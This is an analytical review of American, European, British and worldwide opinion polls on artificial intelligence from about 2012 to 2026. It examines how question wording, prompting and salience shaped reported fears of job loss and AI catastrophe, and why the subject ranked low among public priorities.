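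People will answer poll questions about subjects they have barely considered. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied Americans interviewed three times between 1956 and 1960. When asked whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people changed sides so often, and with so little pattern, that he concluded many had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random.

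John Zaller gave a gentler account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have a mix of half-formed and conflicting thoughts about a political subject, and answer a survey from whichever come to mind at that moment. A question that mentions extinction might remind someone of *The Terminator*, and one about household chores might remind them of a robot vacuum cleaner, so the same person could sincerely answer the first with alarm and the second cheerfully.

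If people were answering at random, officials had no latent public worry to fear. If they instead had real but conflicting thoughts about AI, news coverage that kept drawing attention to the frightening ones could have turned vague unease into a demand for action. Scherer warned in 2017 that a major book, documentary or news story could quickly turn undecided people into strong supporters of regulation. Researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly to tell which account is right, but these were one-off polls. In Monmouth's poll, informed and uninformed people gave similar answers, which suggests that even the uninformed were drawing on something, perhaps films or a general suspicion of machines. This evidence is weak, though, because pure guessing among four answers would have produced roughly 50 percent worried.

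### The same questions asked twice in April 2023

Comparing different pollsters' results is a poor way to study the effect of question order, because their polls also differ in many other ways. In April 2023, YouGov came closer to an experiment by asking Americans about AI and extinction twice within about a week.

In the poll of 3 April, 20,810 adults answered three questions. They first said whether they thought AI would overtake human intelligence. They then read about an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders, citing "profound risks to society and humanity," had called for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems, and they said whether they supported a pause. Finally, they said how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth."

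After comments from journalists and social media users, YouGov ran a revised poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and asked about the pause after the questions about extinction. It also began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI as one of nine possible causes, and let people answer that AI could not possibly cause extinction. YouGov randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings of the pause question.

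| | 3 April | 7–11 April |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 46% |
| Not concerned | 40% | 47% |
| Support a pause, original wording | 69% | 61% |
| Support a pause, no arguments given | not asked | 57% |
| Support a pause, arguments from both sides | not asked | 60% |

Concern did not fall when YouGov removed the alarming letter from the lead-in. By AI Impacts' figures, the share of people who were not concerned rose seven points, and the rise seems to have come from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from about 13 percent to about 7. YouGov asked about concern only if people had not called extinction by AI impossible. Ten percent had called it impossible, and if AI Impacts counted them as not concerned, some of them may simply have preferred "impossible" to "not sure."

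Question order may still matter, because the revised poll had an alarming lead-in of its own. Before YouGov named any cause, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Once it named causes, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be concerned about it ending. Naming a danger evidently produces concern about it. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, well above aliens, so the 46 percent figure for AI reflects some real concern, but part of it is concern that people will express about almost anything on a list.

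Support for a pause fell from 69 to 61 percent even with the original wording, which mentioned only one side's arguments. YouGov randomly assigned respondents this wording or one of two others, and the other two results came within four points of it. This is evidence against the one-sided wording as the reason for the drop. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tried. But each version went to only about 330 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly five points on each result, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The eight-point drop is too large to be chance alone. The new question order, the fading of the news about the letter, or the change from all adults to citizens may have caused it, but two polls are not enough to separate these possible causes.

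People sounded much less worried that same week when asked a different kind of question. On 14 April Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults in an attempt to replicate and extend YouGov's work. It asked how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects AI could have on them or on society. AI Impacts records that 8 percent worried "a lot" or "nearly all the time," and 71 percent "only a little bit" or "not at all," even though nearly half the country could say that extinction by AI concerned them.

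### Jobs and daily life

The larger surveys of the period concentrated on less drastic effects of AI, about which people were both more worried and more hopeful. Northeastern University and Gallup surveyed 3,297 adults by mail between 15 September and 10 October 2017. According to AI Impacts, 73 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. 76 percent expected it to fundamentally change how people live and work within ten years, and about three quarters of those thought the change would be for the better. So at least some people who expected a net loss of jobs still thought AI would change life and work for the better.

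The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington, had found more negative views in a survey from 1 to 15 May 2017, presented in its *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017). The survey's best-known result, as summarised in the Benton Institute's *Automation in Everyday Life*, is that 72 percent of respondents were worried, and 33 percent enthusiastic, about a future in which robots and computers can do many human jobs. Pew asked about worry and enthusiasm separately, so respondents could report both, and at least 5 percent did.

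For driverless cars, Pew Research Center (2017) asked about worry and enthusiasm in random order, so that neither question could consistently influence answers to the other. Fifty-three percent were at least somewhat worried and 39 percent at least somewhat enthusiastic, a much narrower gap than for jobs.

People did not necessarily expect to suffer themselves. Fortune's *Robots Are Coming for Someone Else's Job, Americans Say* (2017) highlighted Pew's finding that 77 percent thought robots would take over many jobs in the coming decades, but only 30 percent thought robots would replace their own. This is a plausible reason why widespread concern would produce few votes, even on job loss, the danger from AI that people found easiest to imagine.

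The Wisconsin survey did not ask about extinction, but it found that the possible misuse of AI by people ranked alongside job losses. Calice and colleagues reported that 65 percent of respondents thought AI would probably displace workers, and the same share thought it would probably give some people too much power. Among ten possible uses of AI, foreign countries spreading false information about election candidates concerned the most people, at 56 percent.

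### What people said in their own words

Pew's survey of November 2021 comes closest to showing what worried people when they were not given a list of concerns to choose from. Its sample is also among the best American ones of the period. Pew Research Center (2022) surveyed 10,260 adults between 1 and 7 November, all from a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random, so the results do not depend on people who volunteer for online polls.

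Pew described AI programs as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do," such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how their increased use in daily life made people feel. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that 37 percent were more concerned than excited, 18 percent more excited than concerned, and 45 percent equally both. The result barely changed when Pew Research Center (2023) asked again in December 2022 with a different introduction. But by June 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited had reached 52 percent, according to Pew Research Center.

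The 45 percent probably includes many people with no particular view. Pew offered no "not sure" answer to this question, and fewer than 1 percent left it blank. Pew did offer that answer when it asked the same respondents whether designers could make AI programs that consistently reach fair decisions in complex situations, and 41 percent chose it.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life, by 45 percent to 31. A party might have tried to build on a gap of that size, but no clear partisan gap had appeared in 2018 over high-level machine intelligence.

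Pew then asked the people who were more concerned than excited about AI what concerned them most, and coders sorted the answers into categories. This group was 37% of adults, so multiplying each category's share by 0.37 gives the approximate share of all adults who were in the group and gave that reason.

| Reason | Share of those more concerned than excited | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs | 19% | 7% |
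| Privacy, surveillance or hacking | 16% | 6% |
| Loss of human connection and qualities | 12% | 4% |
| AI becoming too powerful | 8% | 3% |
| People misusing AI | 8% | 3% |
| Relying on AI too much | 7% | 3% |
| Failures and flaws in AI | 6% | 2% |

The 3 percent who mentioned AI becoming too powerful are the survey's closest measure of unprompted fear of AI catastrophe. Some of them may have meant only that AI would outdo people at many tasks. But the figure may also miss people who had this fear, because the question was about daily life, which is unlikely to bring extinction to mind, and the table leaves out the 45 percent with mixed feelings. If those people had named AI's power at the same rate, the total would still be under 7 percent.

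The Stevens poll, two months earlier, had asked people directly about similar worries, and 71 percent were concerned about loss of jobs and 74 percent about loss of privacy. For each of these worries, the share of people who raised it unprompted was a tenth or less of the share who called it concerning when asked. The drop was proportionally largest for fear of AI's power. Almost as many Americans called uncontrollable AI concerning as called job losses concerning, but fewer than half as many raised AI's power unprompted as raised job losses.

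## What European, British and worldwide surveys asked and found

Several American pollsters asked people outright whether AI threatened the human race. Over the same years, the European Commission ran much larger surveys that asked whether robots steal jobs, whether they are good for society and whether they need careful management. These surveys are part of Eurobarometer, a series of polls the Commission has run across the EU since the 1970s. Interviewers choose people largely at random and mostly visit them at home, so the samples are better than the volunteer panels behind many American polls. But the questions are poorly suited to measuring fear of AI catastrophe.

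### Robots, 2012 and 2014

For TNS Opinion & Social's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), interviewers questioned 26,751 people aged 15 and over in 27 countries in February and March 2012. They first read out a definition, which is reproduced in Gnambs and Appel's *Are robots becoming unpopular?*. It described a robot as a machine that could help people with everyday tasks without constant guidance, such as a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner or a machine for search and rescue. The definition does not suggest a machine more capable than a person.

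Respondents then said whether their view of robots was very positive, fairly positive, fairly negative or very negative. They also heard a series of statements and said whether they totally agreed, tended to agree, tended to disagree or totally disagreed with each.

Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) reported that 70 percent of the Europeans surveyed had a positive view of robots, though only 12 percent had ever used one. In Sweden and Denmark 88 percent were positive, while in Greece 44 percent were negative. The belief that robots steal jobs was more common in countries that the economic crisis had hit hard, so some of the hostility probably had more to do with unemployment than with robots.

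The survey also asked where robots should be used as a priority and where governments should ban them. Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* reports the British answers. Military and security uses were the most popular priority, chosen by 64 percent, while 61 percent wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. Many who chose military and security uses may have been thinking of bomb disposal. Even so, people who mainly feared that machines would turn on their makers would be unlikely to make military use their top priority.

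Interviewers returned in late 2014 and questioned 27,801 people in 28 countries. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) reports that the share with a positive view of robots had fallen to 64 percent. In response to new questions, only 35 percent said they would feel comfortable travelling in a driverless car, and 66 percent said civilian drones threatened privacy. Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a Commission presentation of the results, reports that more than a third expected robots to be able to do at least part of their job one day.

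### From robots to AI, 2017 to 2021

The European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 460* (2017) was a face-to-face survey of nearly 30,000 people. Respondents judged statements about "robots and artificial intelligence" together, rather than robots alone as in earlier surveys, so they could not approve of one and object to the other. The Center for the Governance of AI notes that fewer than half had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year.

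The Commission asked about several of the same statements again for Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024), which is based on 26,415 interviews. The table gives the share who agreed in each survey. The 2017 figure for stealing jobs is the 2024 figure plus the fall since 2017 reported in the 2024 survey.

| Statement | 2012 (robots) | 2014 (robots) | 2017 (robots and AI) | 2024 (robots and AI) |
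|---|---|---|---|---|
| They require careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| They are a good thing for society | 76% | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| They steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |

Gnambs and Appel combined the answers of 80,396 people from the first three surveys to test whether Europeans were turning against robots. The average general attitude, scored from 0 to 9, fell modestly from 6.2 in 2012 to 5.8 in 2017 and stayed on the positive side of the scale. Comfort with a robot assistant at work fell more, from 5.1 to 4.2. One explanation they discuss is that people like a new technology while it is far away and notice its drawbacks as it approaches.

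The change of wording complicates the comparison, because respondents in 2017 were judging AI as well as robots. But about half of the decline in general attitudes had happened by 2014, when the statements were still only about robots.

In November 2019, the Eurobarometer included a separate set of questions on AI, which the German data archive's entry for the survey, GESIS's *Eurobarometer 92.3* (2020), lists as new. According to EU Reporter, 27,382 people in the EU were interviewed. The European Commission's press release *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020) gave the main results. Fifty-one percent said public policy had to intervene to ensure ethical uses of AI, 50 percent named healthcare as an area where AI could do most good, and 80 percent wanted to know when a digital service or mobile application was using AI. The press release also presented a separate survey on digital life,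 conducted that December with 27,498 people, and the two samples are easily confused.

The Commission asked about AI again in a 2021 survey that covered many technologies, and conducted a comparable survey in 2024. Verian's *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* reports that in the 2024 survey, 55 percent expected AI to have positive effects over the next 20 years and 35 percent expected negative ones. Twenty years is long enough to include dangers that most people would not expect before the next election. But "negative" could mean anything from less interesting office work to human extinction.

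### Why nearly everyone wanted careful management

The statement about careful management produced the highest figures in the series, which can look like evidence of alarm. When Zhang and Dafoe put it to Americans in 2018, 82 percent agreed and 6 percent disagreed. In the EU a year earlier, 88 percent agreed and 7 percent disagreed.

Most of the gap between the two publics comes from people who gave no opinion. Among people who gave one, about 93 percent of both Americans (82 ÷ 88) and Europeans (88 ÷ 95) agreed. The Americans answered online and could select "don't know." Under Eurobarometer's 2024 questionnaire, interviewers should record that answer only when someone volunteers it. If they did the same in 2017, that would explain why fewer Europeans gave it.

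The statement is hard to disagree with because the alternative seems to be careless management. People manage cars, medicines and electricity carefully without expecting them to end civilisation. The statement also doesn't specify who should manage the technology or what they should prevent, so a factory owner worried about accidents and a philosopher worried about extinction can both totally agree. Respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content probably adds a few percentage points to the result.

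Answers to other questions confirm that people could agree that AI needs careful management without fearing it. In 2017, 88 percent of Europeans said robots and AI needed careful management and 68 percent said they were good for society, so at least 56 percent must have said both. The American survey allows a more direct check because it also asked about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, and only 12 percent chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction." Even if all of them wanted careful management, at least 70 percent of American adults agreed with the statement without expecting the worst outcome.

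Between 2012 and 2017, European attitudes to robots worsened, but the share who wanted careful management fell from 91 to 88 percent. Each survey covered about 27,000 people, so sampling error is well under a percentage point and there was probably a small decline, although the change of wording may have contributed. A measure of fear should have risen, but agreement had little room to rise from 91 percent, which is another reason the statement is a poor measure of worry.

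To test the effect of changing "robots" to "AI", Zhang and Dafoe randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the statement, about AI, robots or both. The differences in responses were too small to distinguish from chance. The Commission's change of wording probably had little effect on responses to this statement, at least if Europeans reacted as Americans did. The result also suggests that people were responding mostly to the words "careful management" and would have agreed with the same statement about almost any powerful technology.

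By 2024 the interviewers' definition of AI mentioned ChatGPT, and their examples of robots included automatic supermarket tills. Agreement with the statement had fallen to 84 percent, with 51 percent totally agreeing, even though the public had far more experience of AI than in 2017.

The Commission itself read a specific purpose into this vague statement. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the 84 percent thought AI required careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace." The statement interviewers read out did not mention privacy, transparency or the workplace. Many respondents may have had these in mind, since the survey was about work, but the data support the Commission's addition no more than they would support a campaigner who added "to prevent human extinction."

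### The worries that respondents could choose

The surveys of Europeans covered several worries, most prominently job loss. In 2017, about 74 percent agreed that robots and AI would destroy more jobs than they created. Privacy came up in 2014 in connection with drones. Discrimination and a lack of accountability were key concerns in an earlier EU survey on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence across Europe*, which reports its own survey of 4,006 people in eight countries.

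The known Eurobarometer statements do not mention loss of human control or extinction. The 2024 questionnaire marks the statements that the Commission carried over from 2017, which cover jobs destroyed, jobs stolen, benefits to society and careful management. The statements that Gnambs and Appel and Robohub report from 2012 and 2014 add only that robots are necessary for hard or dangerous work. The evidence for 2019 and 2021 is weaker. The Commission's summary of the 2019 answers covers ethics, healthcare and disclosure, but it is a press release and may leave questions out. However, the Commission is unlikely to have asked Europeans about extinction without reporting the answer, so probably no Eurobarometer before 2023 offered AI catastrophe as a possible worry.

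If so, the series cannot show whether fear of catastrophe was widespread or absent among Europeans. A respondent who feared superintelligence could report a negative view of robots and agree that they needed careful management, but a taxi driver worried about losing work could give the same answers.

Eurobarometer gave no figure for fear of AI catastrophe, so officials who relied on it could not have learned from it that the public was indifferent. This weakens one version of the claim that officials neglected the danger because voters did not care. Officials may have inferred indifference from the subject's absence in letters, newspapers and election campaigns, but they could have measured public concern by adding a question to the survey.

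There was a reasonable case for not asking about losing control of superintelligent machines, since many people would have invented an opinion on the spot. In the same year that fewer than half of Europeans had recently come across AI, only 9 percent of the British public said they had heard of "machine learning," the technique behind most modern AI. That figure is from an Ipsos MORI study for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, cited by the Center for the Governance of AI. But the Commission did ask about other unfamiliar uses of technology, including how people who had never used a robot would feel about one operating on them.

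Departmental responsibilities probably explain the choice of questions better than any wish to avoid the subject of AI catastrophe. The Commission's department for the information society requested the 2012 robot survey, its employment department requested the 2024 one, and each asked about its own area of work. AI catastrophe was no department's main responsibility, so none had an obvious reason to pay for a question about it.

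Other European organisations also asked about near-term dangers. Consumer groups in nine EU countries surveyed roughly 11,500 people in late 2019, with panels of just over 1,000 in four countries and 1,500 in the other five. BEUC, their umbrella organisation, used the results in its *Survey* to demand protection against discrimination and manipulation. A 2017 EU consultation on robotics and AI covered data protection, values, liability and competitiveness, according to *Europeans express positive views on AI and robotics*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Respondents considered EU rules about equally urgent for driverless cars, medical robots, care robots, drones and the technological enhancement of human bodies.

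### How the Commission used the answers

In the introduction to its 2012 robot survey, the Commission called robotics a key technology for Europe's competitiveness and complained that "misconceptions and fears" often influence how the public sees robots. It said a better understanding of public opinion was necessary to improve the image of robots and increase acceptance. A survey meant to help reduce public worry would naturally concentrate on fears that might stop people from buying or working with a robot.

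The publicity followed the same line, suggesting that familiarity would make people less suspicious of robots. In a memo that September, the European Commission (2012) pointed out that 88 percent of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 68 percent of those without, and linked robots to industrial competitiveness. After the 2014 survey, euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on autonomous systems published by the EC* began its key findings with the 82 percent of robot users who thought well of robots. The surveys offer only weak support for the idea that familiarity improves opinion, because people who already liked robots were more likely to have bought one. Approval also fell between 2012 and 2014, while the share of Europeans who had used a robot rose from one in eight to one in seven.

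By 2020 the Commission was using the surveys to support regulation as well as adoption. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, called the December 2019 results on digital life a "strong signal" that people thought the EU's digital strategy was right. The finding that half of Europeans wanted public intervention to keep AI ethical also suited the Commission, which was preparing rules. Its *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which accompanied the draft AI Act, divided the risks of AI into risks to safety and security and risks to fundamental rights. The worries in the surveys fit these categories fairly well, but this doesn't necessarily mean that public opinion shaped the rules, since the Commission chose both the survey questions and the policy categories.

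Pollsters were still interested in reluctant users after AI became far more capable. In a 2026 Eurobarometer, the European Commission asked what was holding people back from using AI. The Commission's *Children's protection online a high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) lists privacy (39 percent), inaccurate information (36 percent) and ethical problems or misuse (32 percent) among the answers.

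### British and worldwide polls

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented a representative sample of about 1,000 British adults with eight common stories about the future of AI, four hopeful and four fearful. One of the fearful stories was an uprising, in which AI becomes too powerful and turns against people. Respondents rated how concerned and how excited each story made them, and only one story, about AI making life easier, produced more excitement than concern.

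Many Britons said they were frightened when given frightening stories about AI, much as Americans did when YouGov gave them a list of possible causes of extinction. The British respondents also felt unable to influence how AI developed, and many attributed this to the power of companies or governments. People who think nothing they do will matter are unlikely to base their vote on an issue, however much it worries them.

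The broadest survey of the period was the 2019 World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries on behalf of the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Gallup asked whether machines that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In Europe 43 percent expected mostly harm, compared with 47 percent in North America and 11 percent in East Asia. Dreksler and colleagues describe a similar pattern in many later surveys, with people in China and India often more optimistic than people in the United States and Britain.

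The European figure in the World Risk Poll is higher than the 30 percent of respondents who reported a negative view of robots and AI in Eurobarometer's 2017 survey. The surveys differ in too many ways for the gap to prove a change of opinion. One plausible reason for the gap is that Eurobarometer's respondents were judging robots and AI in general, including helpful machines that already existed, while the World Risk Poll's question was about thinking machines over the next two decades.

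## How AI ranked among the public's priorities, and why it ranked low

In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The same month, Gallup asked a different sample of 1,013 adults to name the most important problem facing the country, and about two of them named computers or technology (Gallup, *Economy and Personal Finance*, 2023).

The first result measures concern and the second salience, and the gap between them is very large.

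### What the most important problem question measures

In most months Gallup telephones about 1,000 randomly chosen adults and asks them to name the most important problem facing the country "today." Its coders sort the answers into nearly fifty categories. People may name several problems but seldom do. The percentages for April 2023 add up to 121, so the average person gave about 1.2 answers.

When polls ask about worry, a person can say they are very concerned about AI, nuclear weapons and asteroids alike. In Gallup's survey, people name little more than one problem each, so a subject's share of mentions depends on what else is going wrong in the country. Diseases, chiefly the coronavirus, had 26 percent of mentions in August 2021, according to Gallup's *Mood of the Nation* (2022), and less than half a percent in September 2022. Inflation rose from 1 percent to 17 percent between September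 2021 and September 2022. Americans still cared about disease, but prices had become more pressing.

This crowding out could hide a good deal of worry about AI. If many people had ranked AI just behind inflation, the share naming it should have risen as inflation eased. Between October 2022 and April 2023, the share naming any economic problem fell from 46 to 29 percent. The number of people naming technology rose from zero to two, while the share naming guns rose five points, the government four and crime two. So AI does not seem to have ranked just behind inflation for many people.

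The political scientist Christopher Wlezien has pointed out that the question also mixes up how important a subject is with how badly it is going. Someone might care most about national defence but never mention it because the defences seem to be in order. Similarly, someone might think AI matters enormously but not mention it because they see no problem with it yet, and the word "today" in the question makes that more likely.

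Far more people choose a problem when a poll lists it as an option, and this is true of other subjects as well as AI. Research!America's *Which of the following would you say are the most serious long-term* (2018) let people choose as many long-term national issues as they liked. Climate change got 39 percent, nuclear war 31 percent, and "ocean extinctions and fishing colony collapses" 20 percent. In Gallup's unprompted question, the category for the environment, pollution and climate change never rose above 5 percent in the second half of 2021. A large drop from prompted to unprompted answers is therefore normal, but AI fell unusually close to zero.

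### Technology in Gallup's answers

Gallup has no category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology."

| Months | Surveys | Share naming the category |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2021 | 6 | no line in Gallup's table |
| Early 2022 (apparently January to April) | 4 | 1% in one survey, under 0.5% in three |
| September to December 2022 | 3 | nobody in two surveys, under 0.5% in one |
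| January to April 2023 | 4 | nobody in one survey, under 0.5% in three |
| December 2025 to September 2026 | 10 | 1% in four surveys, under 0.5% in six |

Technology probably has no line for 2021 because almost nobody named it, though coders may have counted a few mentions under "other." Gallup's 1 percent reading in early 2022 came before the release of ChatGPT that November, so mentions could reach that level without a chatbot boom.

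In 2022, Gallup found that an average of 19 percent of Americans instead named the government, 16 percent inflation and 12 percent the economy in general. Immigration, national unity, COVID-19, race relations and crime averaged between 4 and 6 percent each.

The figures for technology probably overstate the salience of AI catastrophe, since the category would also include complaints about social media, screen time or online privacy. They may understate the salience of AI in general, since coders could have put an answer like "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. But they probably would have put most answers about human extinction by AI under technology or "other".

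The readings for 2026 are only slightly higher. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) puts technology at 1 percent in December 2025, and Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) puts it under half a percent in every month from January to July except April. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports 1 percent for August and September. This might be the start of a rise, but a change this small could easily be chance in samples of this size. In the same months, about 30 percent named the government.

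### Rankings from early 2023

Before 2023 hardly anyone asked Americans to rank AI against other dangers, apart from the 2018 survey in which it came near the bottom of fifteen global risks. Several pollsters did so in the first months of 2023, but ChatGPT had by then made AI far more prominent, so their results are more likely to overstate than understate AI's earlier rank.

Public First, a British research company, polled 2,052 American adults online in March. Of seven dangers, AI ranked sixth for how much it worried people and last as a risk to civilization.

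In April, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Forty-two percent picked nuclear war and only 4 percent picked AI, which came last of the five named causes, behind climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic (8 percent). Gallup's survey handicaps AI by asking about the country's problems today, but AI ranked low even when the question was about extinction.

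As with the extinction option in the 2018 survey, a question that allows only one answer doesn't count people who thought AI was a real but lesser danger. When Rethink Priorities asked about AI separately, 9 percent of respondents thought it was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty.

The same poll's finding that few people worried much about AI in daily life is harder to use as a ranking because, as Rethink Priorities points out, it includes no comparison with other subjects. Most people may also get through most days without worrying about nuclear war. The finding shows that people didn't have AI on their minds much, but not that they thought about it less than other dangers.

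AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of some 28 surveys, reported that under 1 percent of people considered AI the most important political issue. The review cites Gallup for this figure, so it does not independently confirm Gallup's result. It also reported that people raised misinformation, automation and surveillance more readily than loss of control over AI. So even people who had AI in mind did not usually think of catastrophe first.

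### Knowledge and news coverage

AI may have ranked low partly because people knew little about it and seldom noticed it. In 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) showed 493 people a list of ten technologies and asked which used AI. According to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, 64 percent ticked social robots and 63 percent virtual assistants such as Siri. Only 36 percent ticked Google Search, 29 percent Google Translate, and 28 percent the recommendations made by Netflix and Amazon. Someone who thinks of AI as robots, and has never encountered one, has no particular reason to call AI a problem facing the country.

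Ignorance probably only partly explains why AI ranked low. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, people who had heard nothing about recent developments in AI were about as worried as people who had heard a lot. Voters also name as priorities subjects that few of them understand in detail, such as the federal debt. And although AI became familiar after 2022, Gallup's category never rose above 1 percent in the 2026 readings. If ignorance had been the main reason for AI's low ranking, this greater familiarity should have raised it more.

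News coverage might matter more than knowledge, since people can learn from it which subjects are public problems. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking of the issues almost matched their ranking in press coverage. This does not show whether the press influenced voters or voters influenced the press, because editors also try to cover what their readers care about.

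*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, provides the longest record for AI. Fast and Horvitz collected the paragraphs that mentioned AI in the *New York Times* from January 1986 to June 2016, and paid online workers to rate each one as optimistic or pessimistic and mark the hopes and fears in it. Coverage rose sharply after 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout the period, but the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level.

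Later studies found much the same emphasis. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, by Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho, examined five large American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Business and technology were the main topics, and journalists mentioned benefits more often than risks, although they tended to be more specific about the risks. In Britain, *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 articles from 2018 and found that nearly 60 percent were about industry products, announcements or initiatives.

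The press gave the danger some attention. Brennen and his colleagues found that 12 percent of the British articles mentioned Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, who often warned about AI. But the placement of AI coverage may be more telling. Readers who saw AI mostly in the business pages, next to product launches, would have learned to think of it much more as something companies sell than as something the government should deal with. None of these studies measured what readers thought, so the effect on salience is an inference.

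### No disaster, and no party to raise the subject

Gallup's figures change quickly after visible disasters. Mentions of guns rose from 1 percent in March 2023 to 7 percent in April, after a shooter killed six people at a school in Nashville on 27 March. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under half a percent in February 2026 to 8 percent in April.

Pandemics are the closest parallel to AI, because experts had warned about them for years before a severe one arrived. In GovAI's 2018 survey, the mean likelihood that respondents gave to a massive spread of infectious disease within ten years works out at about 50 percent, only six points higher than the equivalent figure for harm from AI. Three years later, disease was the largest single category in Gallup's August survey, because people had lived through a pandemic rather than because they had thought harder about epidemiology.

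AI had caused no comparable disaster before 2023. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and people lost jobs and loans because of faulty software, but such harms look like ordinary accidents and injustices and do not obviously suggest a machine that nobody can control. The lack of a disaster is probably the best single explanation for AI's low ranking, because it accounts for both AI's position in Gallup's open-ended answers and its position in the closed lists. AI ranked below nuclear war and pandemics in those lists, and nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and pandemics had killed many millions of people.

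It does not explain everything, because no asteroid has killed large numbers of people in recorded history, yet more people in the Rethink Priorities poll chose an asteroid than AI as the likeliest cause of extinction. They may have been thinking of the dinosaurs, or of films. It is also easy to picture how a big asteroid would kill everybody without hearing an argument for it, whereas the case for AI catastrophe has several steps that a respondent would have to know and accept.

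Politicians can draw public attention to a subject without a disaster by campaigning on it and attacking opponents who neglect it. Neither major party in the United States did this with AI catastrophe before 2023. The best-known American campaign about AI, Andrew Yang's run for the 2020 Democratic nomination, focused on jobs lost to automation and a monthly payment to every adult.

The polls are consistent with AI not being associated with either party, in which case voters who follow their party's position would have had none to follow on AI. Rethink Priorities found that 3 percent of Democrats and 6 percent of Republicans picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, while Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change. AI Impacts reports similar support for regulating AI in both parties.

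But this explanation risks being circular. Parties look for subjects that might win votes, so they may have left AI alone because voters showed no interest in it. To find out which came first, researchers would need a case in which one party took up AI catastrophe for reasons unrelated to public interest and the other did not, and no such case occurred before 2023. The parties' neglect of the issue probably kept its salience low, but that neglect was itself at least partly a result of low salience.

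### How people think about extinction

Perhaps people gave AI catastrophe a low priority because they didn't see extinction as much worse than other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people see extinction this way, with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States.

Their main experiment follows a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes:

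- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone.

Almost everybody ranks no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80 percent dead as worse, and extinction as the worst. The harder question is whether the first gap, between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, is bigger than the second, between 80 percent dead and extinction. If only immediate deaths count, the first gap is four times as large. If the loss of all future generations counts as well, the second may be far larger, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Schubert and his colleagues counted anyone who chose the second gap as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

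They randomly gave other participants altered versions of the story.

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Standard | 23% |
| The victims are zebras instead of people | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| Participants are asked to consider long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a very good and very long future | 77% |

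The first three changes each roughly doubled the share. The researchers concluded that people focus on the death and suffering of those alive at the time, and mostly don't think about the long-term future unless something brings it to mind. They also found that people thought human extinction needed to be prevented.

These results bear on the argument that AI should be a priority because extinction would cut off all future generations. Writers who worried about AI catastrophe before 2023 often relied on that argument, but about three quarters of people given the standard version did not respond as it requires. An official who heard this case for spending money on AI safety could reasonably have expected most voters to be unmoved by it.

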